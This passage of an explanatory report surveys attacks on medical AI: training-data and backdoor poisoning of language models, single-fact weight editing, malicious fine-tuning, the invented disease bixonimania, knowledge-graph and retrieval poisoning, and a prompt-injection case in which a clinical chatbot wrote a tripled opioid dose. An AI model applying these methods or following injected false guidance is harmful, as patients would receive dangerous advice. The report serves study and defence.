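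*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* tested attacks on a system in which participants and a server each train part of the model. Untargeted poisoning cut accuracy on recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 88.87% to 33.87% with the largest number of malicious participants tested. A hospital would notice a drop that large, but targeted poisoning reduced accuracy much less. In *Secure yet fragile*, backdoors planted during joint training on medical images worked up to 100% of the time when the participants' updates were simply averaged. A method that stopped the backdoor completely on one set of images remained highly vulnerable on another.

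Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the shared model with older versions and with other vendors' models. This might expose a backdoor, because the other models are unlikely to contain the same one, but nobody has yet validated the method in a hospital.

### The record of confirmed injuries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists 18 alerts on its *Cybersecurity* page about security flaws in medical devices and their software, issued between June 2013 and January 2025. The agency does not know of any injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in these cases, or of anyone deliberately targeting a device in clinical use. The flaws could still be serious. A 2022 alert warned that someone near a Medtronic MiniMed 600 insulin pump could gain access to it while it was pairing with another device, and make it deliver too much or too little insulin.

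This statement covers only the listed alerts, not poisoned training data, altered hospital records, reports in other incident databases, or regulators outside the United States. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues likewise knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. They mention reported security breaches of pacemakers, but the pacemaker alerts on the FDA's list concern vulnerabilities, including some that a research firm discovered, rather than attacks on patients.

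Weiss's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people* makes a much stronger claim, but its term "cyber incidents" includes accidents. One example is a calibration error in a recalled device for aligning implants in spinal surgery, with eight reported injuries.

Accidental faults show that bad device data can hurt people. ECRI's *missed recall warnings a growing safety risk for home diabetes device users* cites recalls of glucose sensors that may read too high and hide low blood sugar, the same error the simulated attacker tried to cause. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which can falsely detect a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the user responds. By 28 October the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

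A fault like this affects many pumps at once, so the reports form a pattern that the manufacturer can investigate. An attack on one person might produce a single report of low blood sugar, which is a common complication of insulin treatment. The doctor would have little reason to suspect another cause unless someone compared the app's readings with those stored in the sensor or with a blood test.

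## Medical misinformation planted in training text

False medical text in a language model's training data could affect everyone who asks the model about that subject, whereas a falsified glucose reading can mislead the software that advises one patient. Developers train these models on collections of text so large that nobody can read more than a tiny part of them, and much of the text is copied from public websites.

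In the first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the developer's software adjusts the model's learned numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. As with ratings in a recommender, the procedure does not account for whether the text is true.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to make a model's medical output more harmful. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection popular with language model developers.

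### Which medical text outsiders can change

The team chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and searched The Pile for them. It found more than 14 million references, according to TechSpot. Depression, stroke and blood pressure came up most often, while specific drug names were among the rarest terms.

The team then sorted The Pile's sources by whether an outsider could add false text if someone rebuilt the collection today. The open sources included general web pages, files on the code-sharing site GitHub, posts on Hacker News and StackExchange, and user-uploaded subtitles. The moderated sources included court opinions, patents, books and the research papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. PubMed supplied most of the medical text, but about 27.4% of the medical concepts came from open sources, as Artsi, Sorin and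 colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

Parts of this division are debatable. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as moderated but acknowledge that a false edit made just before someone copies the site could get through. PubMed also contains papers on treatments that later research has superseded, so a model can learn bad advice from it even without an attack.

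### Replacing real text with false articles

The team used GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles in the style of medical research within 24 hours. It wrote 5,000 articles on each of ten topics in a field and kept other topics as controls. According to the study's supplement, those 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

A real attacker would have to publish such articles online and wait for a developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, to collect them. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, an attacker could hide the text in a page's code so that visitors would not see it. In the experiment, the researchers published nothing online and directly replaced some of the real training text with the false articles.

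The first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters each and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One trained on clean text, while the other six each trained on text with false articles about one of the three fields, at a rate of either 0.5% or 1%. At 0.5%, about 157 million tokens were false. Since 50,000 articles contain about 30 million tokens, a model would have trained on each false article about five times. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the attacked topics and on medical topics the false articles did not cover.

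The team then looked for the smallest share that still had an effect. For this it used false articles about vaccines and larger models, with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. The smallest share with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%:

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens

That is about 2,000 articles, or 1,500 pages, which cost $5 to generate. According to the study, as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This presumably means 4.8 percentage points, or about five more harmful passages in every hundred, because reviewers read only hundreds of passages, too few to detect a relative increase of 4.8%.

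The models in this test completed short openings instead of answering questions. More than half of the vaccine openings were about risks, side effects or safety, the subjects most likely to bring out false claims about vaccines. The increase could be smaller for ordinary questions. The reviewers judged only the text, so the study does not measure harm to patients.

Three simple remedies did not significantly reduce the harmful output. The team instructed the model to follow the best evidence, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract before each completion, and further trained one model, whose training text was 0.1% false, on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Chatbots might make better use of the first two remedies because, unlike these models, they are trained to follow instructions.

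### Why medical exams did not reveal the damage

Hospitals and developers often judge a medical model by its exam results. Alber and colleagues gave clean and poisoned models five medical tests, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions based on professional board exams. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones.

One likely reason is that few of the questions concern the attacked topics. Models this small may also do little better than guess on medical exams, which would leave them little accuracy to lose. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, a far more capable model, also kept most of its exam performance in a later experiment with poisoned fine-tuning.

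### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking what a model writes. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "metformin – may treat – type 2 diabetes". The graph contained 416,302 triplets linking 21,706 concepts, which software had extracted from PubMed. The check works as follows:

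1. GPT-4 extracts triplets from the passage.
2. A smaller language model matches each one to the nearest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" counts as "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph does not contain the resulting triplet, the program flags the passage as potentially harmful.

The program handles negative statements differently because the graph consists almost entirely of positive ones. The matching step would turn "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" into the claim that aspirin may treat it. The graph does not contain that claim, so the program would flag a true sentence. To prevent this, the program checks for negations and reverses its result when it finds one.

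The check flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7%. The supplement gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. If all these figures describe the same passages, about 71% of them were harmful, and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

That would be a serious problem in practice, where most answers are harmless. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 46 of them but also flag about 536 of the 950 harmless answers, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. The check may still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more carefully.

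Most of the errors seem to come from extracting the triplets and from gaps in the graph. The lookup had an F1 score of 99.3% when tested on triplets taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them. The choice of graph also matters, since a second one, built from a US government collection of medical vocabularies, recognised only about 11% of true, harmless relationships because it contained mostly synonyms.

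Any check of this kind will miss some errors. A triplet linking a drug to a disease has no place for the dose or the patient's age, so the program could pass an answer that recommends the right drug at ten times the right dose. It could also pass an answer that leaves out an essential warning. A valid new treatment would trigger a false alarm until someone updated the graph, and the program would treat any error that entered the graph from PubMed as fact.

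### The 250-document backdoor

If an attack's success depends on the share of false text, attacks become more expensive as training collections grow. Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles, which would still cost less than $100.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for one type of attack, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with model size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to this text, each with an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish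 after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share of the training data. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens.

| Training text | False text needed at a fixed share of 0.001% | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
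| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 tokens | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 20 million tokens | 0.00002% |

The attacker is much better off if an attack takes a fixed number of planted documents rather than a fixed share of the training text. When a developer collects more text, the attacker then has more places to plant documents but does not need to plant more of them.

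The same rule probably does not apply to medical facts. The trigger phrase is unlikely to appear elsewhere in the training data, so more clean text does not contradict the link between the trigger and the gibberish. True claims about vaccines do contradict false ones, and a larger collection normally contains more true claims. An attacker may therefore need false claims to make up a certain share of the text about vaccines to change what a model writes about them.

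Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the results of *Layer of Truth*, in which Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on true and false versions of the same facts. More than 55% of responses changed from correct to false, but at poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, far higher than in the other two experiments.

The gibberish backdoor would also do little harm in a medical chatbot, because anyone would notice the gibberish and it would appear only when the chatbot read text containing the trigger. A chatbot that has learned a false claim about vaccines repeats it in fluent, plausible answers without any trigger. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier research had found harder to plant.

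In one of the study's smaller experiments, which comes closer to real danger, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack also relied on a trigger. Abtahi and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 500 poisoned samples may likewise be too low for attacks that have to override correct information.

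### Editing a fact inside a finished model

An attacker who can get hold of a finished model can alter it directly instead of poisoning its training text. Hospitals may prefer models they can download and run on their own computers, because this keeps patient data private. Several groups may handle such a model before a hospital downloads it, and any of them could alter it. For example, one group may publish the model, and another may adapt it to medicine and upload the new version.

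Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* how someone could change a single fact this way. Part of a language model works somewhat like a lookup table. A grid W of some of the model's weights (also called parameters) turns a key k, representing a subject such as insulin, into a value Wk, representing what the model associates with that subject. For insulin, this value leads the model to write that insulin treats hyperglycemia, or high blood sugar.

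The attacker first calculates a different value, v′, that makes the model likely to write "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead. The attacker then changes W so that the key for insulin produces v′. In simplified form:

new W = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new W by k gives v′. For a key orthogonal to k, the added term is zero, so the result stays the same. This is why the edit can change one fact and leave most others unchanged. Because many keys overlap, the full method adds a correction.

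Han and colleagues changed about 1.1% of a model's weights and tested 1,025 false biomedical statements. After the edits, the models were much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the team reworded the sentence. The models' general ability to predict text did not change. In another test, Llama-3 8B changed its answers to 36% of questions from a US medical licensing exam, though not necessarily to wrong ones. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

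The hash check described for scans would reveal such an edit if the hospital compared its copy of the model with the developer's official version. It would not help with a version that someone else had adapted to medicine, because legitimate changes also alter the hash. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose creators edited a model with a similar method. They published it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how people might download a tampered model without knowing it.

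### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Fine-tuning on false examples is simpler than editing weights and can change a model's advice on a whole type of decision. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 notes on hospital patients and generated both good and bad advice for each. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The bad advice discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs (ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin) and called for unnecessary scans. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation:

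| Model | Advice in training | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Good | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | Bad | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Good | 100% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Bad | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

The models also produced plausible reasons for the bad advice, which would make it harder for a patient to recognise as wrong. Newer models were not reliably safer than older ones, and Llama-3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama-2 models.

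Most of GPT-4o's scores on three medical tests changed little. The largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, on one test after the drug attack. That is more than chance would easily explain, but a hospital could detect it only by comparing the model with a version trained without the planted misinformation.

This attack needed a large proportion of bad examples. Its effect grew with that proportion, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. This also suggests that false advice has to outweigh correct advice when no trigger separates the two. Someone who slips a few bad examples into a hospital's training data would probably achieve little, so a more realistic attacker would fine-tune the model themselves and distribute it.

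Yang and colleagues tested two ways to detect a poisoned model. The first was to look for unusually large weights, which poisoned models tended to have, but it is hard to tell what is unusual without a clean model for comparison. The second was to reword the questions. This reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average, so a model whose advice changes with the wording may be poisoned. However, an attacker can include reworded questions in the fine-tuning data, which shrank the reduction to about 10 points.

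### Do filtering and further training remove the poison?

Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text from web pages before training a model on them. After this pretraining, they train the model further to give helpful and safe answers, a stage called post-training. Alber and colleagues' false articles did not go through such filters, and their models did not have full post-training. The experiment therefore does not show that $5 worth of articles would change a current chatbot's advice.

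Other findings also favour defenders. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic points out that developers can inspect both the data and the finished model after attackers have committed to their text.

Research from 2026 gives less reason to rely on these safeguards:

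- **Web filters.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders add to ordinary websites, and follows it through the extraction and quality filtering that decide what enters a training collection. Less conspicuous ways of inserting the text were still effective.
- **Filters for fine-tuning data.** *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the filtering set-ups found none of the poisoned examples.
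- **Checks on the whole dataset.** *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned examples that appear to teach a model to be concise but also change its attitude towards a chosen target. The attack, tested on GPT-4.1 and three other models, can survive defences that screen or reword the training data.
- **Post-training.** In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a tiny fraction of the pretraining text stated a link between a trigger and an action as if it were a fact, and the finished AI agent later acted on it. The study concludes that developers cannot assume post-training will remove such poison.

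The agent experiment is the most relevant to medicine, because false medical articles also work by stating claims as facts. But it used a trigger, so correct information did not compete with the planted claim. Researchers still don't know how many false articles it would take to change a leading chatbot's advice about a vaccine after filtering and post-training. None of the experiments described here shows that anyone has corrupted a medical model in use this way.

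Quality filters are probably a weak defence against this kind of text, because a well-written false article resembles a good one. Choosing sources by who moderates them looks more promising in medicine than in most subjects. In The Pile, leaving out the open sources would have removed only about a quarter of the medical concepts but most of an outsider's opportunities to plant false text. Choosing training sources this way would not protect an assistant from false documents it finds when it searches for an answer.

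## Invented papers and poisoned medical reference sources

In April 2024, several AI chatbots described an eye condition called bixonimania as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented it weeks earlier. Her experiment is one of the few documented cases in which planted medical documents changed what publicly available chatbots told people.

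### An invented eye condition

Osmanovic Thunström teaches students in medicine and psychology, and had noticed that few of them knew where language models get their text. She wanted an example they could trace from its first mention, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her invented disease, bixonimania, supposedly gave people sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids from the blue light of screens.

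Her team published two blog posts in March 2024. Two preprints, research papers that no journal has reviewed, followed on the server Preprints.org. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May. Both contained signs that they were fake:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".
- The author's university and the city it was supposedly in do not exist.
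- The ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, not to eye or skin medicine.
- The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*.
- At least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

The second paper's abstract alone contained a clue that the study was invented. According to *Bixonimania* (2024), volunteers spent twelve hours a day under blue light with a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, but light in that range is mostly green, yellow and red.

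### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment for *Nature* in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the main chatbot answers from that report, all from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Futurism adds the search engine Perplexity to the list.

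Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot she was testing first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

She attributes the result largely to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But the chatbots probably found the text by searching the web, which would make this a case of retrieval poisoning rather than poisoned training data. They repeated the claim within weeks of the first blog post, and the first preprint came out only four days before the end of April, whereas developers usually take months to release a model trained on new text.

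In May 2026, a popular social media thread falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. A Substack article, *Bixonimania*, traces the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about any health topic each day. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), says users were misled. This also goes beyond the published evidence, which consists of chatbot answers that researchers and journalists obtained. None of these accounts identifies a patient who acted on such an answer.

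### The article that cited the fake paper

In November 2024 the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones 3.1. The article called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints. The study did not measure bixonimania, but the disease offered a convenient explanation for the correlation between screen time and severity.

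*Cureus*, which had published the article, retracted it on 30 March 2026 after *Nature* asked about it. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly let AI tools find references that they then don't read. *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports a steep rise that year in tips about invented references, which would fit her suspicion, but nobody has shown how this particular citation came about. She also believes that the citation made chatbots' answers about the disease more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it.

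Later models did not reliably identify the hoax. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Several chatbots have answered correctly since *Nature* published its report, but this is weak evidence that they are better at detecting false medical claims, because a web search for the disease now returns many articles about the hoax.

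### Was the experiment justified?

Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the possible harm low. The symptoms were mild, and the papers included statements that they were fake. She argues that people with worse intentions could use the same method, so the public needed to know that it works.

The strongest objection concerns how long the papers stayed online. In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asks whether the team should have left them there. The team had its main result by the end of April 2024, but Preprints.org withdrew both papers only on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" in its notice on the second, *Bixonimania: Exploring the Influence of Blue Light*. The long wait did reveal that a fake paper could pass from chatbots' sources into a journal. But in the meantime, anyone with sore eyes could come across the false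 diagnosis without having agreed to take part. The team could have reduced this risk by withdrawing the papers after the chatbots' first answers and studying citations with a harmless invented term from outside medicine.

### How one abstract changes a ranking of drugs

Banchhor and colleagues could have opened the paper they cited, but much of the medical literature goes into databases without anyone reading it. Full Fact's *Paper Mills*, an article about companies that sell fabricated research, warns that software scans published papers to build databases for drug development and diagnostics.

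Some of these databases are knowledge graphs, like the one Alber and colleagues used to check chatbots' answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether a single false abstract could change the treatments that a graph suggests. Their graph covered 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes, and drew on 3,818,528 papers. Software builds it in three steps:

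1. It finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence of an abstract.
2. It examines the words that connect two names grammatically, and looks up which relationship those words usually express, such as "treats".
3. If papers describe the same pair in different ways, it keeps the most common relationship.

The third step protects well-studied pairs of drugs and diseases, because the true papers outnumber a single false one. It doesn't protect a pair that no paper has connected before, because the attacker's abstract is then the only evidence.

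A second program then ranks drugs for a disease, including drugs that no paper has linked to it. It works much like matrix factorisation in a shop's recommender, with the disease in the place of the customer and the drug in the place of the product, but each type of relationship also has its own list of numbers. In one of the three ranking methods tested, the score is

score(drug, disease) = Σ a(k) × r(k) × b(k)

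where a is the drug's list, b is the disease's, r is the list for "treats", and the sum runs over the positions k in the lists. The program scores every drug and sorts them, so it is a recommender system for treatments.

Suppose a drug has the numbers (0.2, 0.9), the disease has (0.8, 0.1), and both numbers for "treats" are 1. The score is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A false link enters the graph, and the next round of training changes the drug's numbers to (0.7, 0.9) to fit it. The score rises to 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65, and the drug now ranks above every other drug that scored between 0.25 and 0.65.

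Yang, Xu and colleagues first added one false link directly to the graph. The share of promoted drugs in the top ten for the target disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and 48.2% ranked first. They then tested the full attack, in which the attacker can only publish text. Their program, Scorpius, picks a missing link that would promote the drug without being conspicuous, not necessarily the direct link between the drug and the disease. ChatGPT writes an abstract that implies this link, and a smaller biomedical model rewrites it. In 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, adding one such abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

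The software that reads the abstracts was easy to fool even without a language model. In another test, the researchers took real abstracts and swapped in the names of an unrelated drug and disease. The software linked at least 30% of these pairs. When the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, leaving the text barely readable, it still linked at least 20%.

### Which drugs are exposed, and what the ranking affects

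Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, just as films with few ratings were in the early experiments on fake profiles. The main test used 80 of the drugs that appear most often in the literature, so it may understate the risk for a newly launched product. Promoting a drug for every disease at once with a single abstract was much harder.

A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from reviewed articles. Larger and more varied graphs were less vulnerable. Yang, Xu and colleagues also tried to filter out the false material. A strict filter on suspicious links greatly weakened the attack, but it also discarded many true links and made the graph's suggestions worse. GPT-4 was a poor detector, since 78.2% of the false abstracts passed even its strict setting.

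All of this took place on a copy of the literature, and nobody published the abstracts. Even if a drug ranked highly, scientists would read about it and test it in a laboratory long before a patient received it, so the most likely harm is wasted research. The danger is greater where software uses a graph without these safeguards, as the program for checking chatbots' answers would.

### Planted text must be found, then believed

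A medical assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation has no fixed ranking of drugs to corrupt. Like the film recommender whose tags researchers altered, it searches by comparing embeddings. An attack on such an assistant has to succeed twice:

chance of a wrong answer = chance that the search returns the planted text × chance that the model then follows it

To cause a wrong answer, a planted document must be retrieved and must then mislead the model. If it is retrieved for 30% of questions and misleads the model in 40% of those cases, 12% of answers go wrong. The two requirements can conflict, because stuffing a document with likely search terms may make it look odd. The model may also ignore or correct a blatant falsehood, such as a claim that insulin raises blood sugar, because it contradicts what the model learned in training.

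Many earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the questions in advance, which made the first step easy. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They attacked a system that compares a patient's image with an archive of images and reports, retrieves the closest match, and has a model read both before it answers.

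Chest X-rays of different people look similar, so their embeddings form a limited number of clusters. The attacker obtains a sample of the archive, sorts it into 40 clusters and plants one image near the centre of each. Using the same method as for an adversarial example, the attacker makes invisible changes to each planted image that move its embedding closer to the centre. A new patient's X-ray is likely to fall near one of these centres and retrieve the planted image with its report.

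A planted report has to be believable, so GPT-5 rewrote genuine reports to include errors on points where doctors might reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding was, which of two similar diseases it suggested, or how soon the patient needed another scan. The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of each archive.

### Accuracy lost to a poisoned archive

Across five models and four kinds of task, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78%. The results for GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays show both steps. The published scores set guessing at zero, and the table converts them to ordinary accuracy:

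| What GPT-5 could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The patient's image alone | 80.7% |
| The image and a clean archive | 86.6% |
| The image and a poisoned archive | 81.7% or 83.4%, depending on the search model |
| Only cases in which the search returned a planted report | 75.0% |

Poisoning the archive removed more than half of the benefit of having one. When the search returned a planted report, GPT-5 did worse than it did overall without an archive, although those cases may also have been harder. Leaving out either the altered images or the false text made the attack much weaker, as one would expect if the attack has to succeed twice.

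Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested seven defences on another set of X-rays. Without any defence, a planted entry was the closest match for 32.6% of queries and among the five closest for 75.9%. The attack was robust to most of the defences, though they describe it as robust to all seven. Discarding entries whose image and text did not fit together lowered the top-five figure to 57.9%, and discarding suspiciously close matches lowered the closest-match figure to 25.2%. A hospital could combine these two defences, though the study did not report testing them together.

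Human review did not help much either. Two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 reports for planted ones. When two of the 200 were planted, the students' average F1 score was 0.09 out of 1. But they saw only the text, and a radiologist with the image might notice that a report understated a finding.

The attacker must be able to add entries to the archive, which for a hospital's own collection probably means an insider or a compromised supplier. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5, LLaVA-Med and small versions of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, none among the strongest today. The accuracy tests gave the model only one retrieved report. With five, a planted report would appear more often, but usually alongside genuine ones that contradict it.

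### A benchmark of poisoned evidence

The second step alone can do far more damage. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, gave models exam questions with a misleading passage already attached. An AI model wrote each passage to support a particular wrong answer by citing an outdated guideline, confusing two similar diseases, reversing a warning about who should not take a drug, or adding a subtle distraction. They kept a passage only if at least two of three AI judges found it subtly wrong. In a later audit, human medical reviewers confirmed 93.9% of the accepted material as plausible and misleading.

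Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when models simply relied on the passages. This drop of 52.4 percentage points is much larger than the one in the X-ray study, mainly because every question came with a planted passage aimed at it. The result shows how models perform after a search has failed completely, but doesn't measure how often searches fail.

Ignoring all retrieved text would prevent the damage, but the model would lose the benefit of genuine evidence, as the table shows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. PubMedQA consists of questions about research papers, and the evidence in this test was genuine. The last column gives the worst result across seven tests, some of which corrupted a chain of reasoning instead of a passage.

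| Method | Poisoned passages | Genuine evidence (PubMedQA) | Worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the passage | 86.4% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Always use the passage | 54.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% | 54.6% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 70.5% | 69.2% |

Astute RAG compares retrieved text with what the model learned in training. It resisted poisoned text well but lost much of the benefit of real evidence. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages support an answer.

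Med-TrustRouter is the researchers' own method. It obtains five answers to each question, including one without the passage, one that uses it and one checked by a second model. A small program estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and keeps the model's original answer unless another is clearly better:

value(a) = estimated gain over the original answer − λ × uncertainty

Here a is one of the five answers, and λ sets how cautious the program is. If a judge model marks the passage as trustworthy, the program skips the usual safety test and chooses between two answers based on the supplied material. The judge recognised more than 92% of the poisoned passages, but the researchers had designed the kinds of poisoning it was tested on. If the judge marked a new kind of poisoned passage as trustworthy, that passage would also skip the safety test.

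The table supports Med-TrustRouter less than its worst-case score suggests. InstructRAG did better on both the poisoned and the genuine passages. Its low worst-case score comes from a small test of corrupted reasoning, with about 97 questions, where the two methods differ by 16 answers. InstructRAG may be the better choice for a hospital worried only about planted documents. Med-TrustRouter needs about six model calls per question, and in the poisoned tests it still changed between 4.0% and 12.9% of correct original answers to wrong ones.

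### Vetting sources without losing new findings

These defences judge documents already in the collection, but operators can also control which documents enter it. An assistant that searched only peer-reviewed journals would have missed the bixonimania blog posts and preprints, but for 16 months it could have found the *Cureus* article. It would also miss genuine results that appear first as preprints, sometimes long before a journal publishes them.

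Requiring a second source would stop an attack that relies on one abstract, but operators would also have to check that the sources are independent. By the end of 2024, two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article described bixonimania, and all five traced back to the same invention. A program that counted mentions would have rated the disease as fairly well supported. Counting separate groups of patients would have correctly given zero, but this is harder to automate.

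Retractions offer a clearer signal, but they come late and often depend on outsiders. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that journals retracted six case reports after its coverage, including one of a man whose heart was supposedly in the wrong place. Its authors could not supply supporting documents. An assistant that searches the current literature can drop a retracted paper the same day. A knowledge graph can do so only if it records which papers support each link and removes a link when its last supporting paper is retracted. A model that learned the claim in training would need a separate correction.

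Any strict rule risks rejecting important discoveries, which can look much like planted ones. A real discovery may rest on a single recent paper, concern a new drug and contradict what the model learned. Treating all such papers as suspect would delay warnings about side effects, which often begin as a few case reports. An assistant could instead show the paper with its status, for example "one preprint, not reviewed, no other study", and leave its usual advice unchanged until a specialist has read the paper. A specialist would have needed only a few minutes to recognize that bixonimania was invented.

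## Prompt injection against clinical chatbots and assistants

Someone who types into a medical chatbot, or writes a letter that it reads, can give the model false text directly, whereas an invented paper can mislead an assistant only if a search finds it. In January 2026, security testers gave invented medical guidance to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a New York health company. The chatbot accepted the guidance and wrote a note with three times the usual dose of an opioid. That same month, Utah announced that Doctronic's software would renew prescriptions for the state's residents.

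### Utah's automated renewals

The programme was the first in the United States in which a state allowed an AI system to take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). It is meant for people with chronic conditions, who may run out of a drug while waiting for a doctor to renew it. The process is set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

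1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
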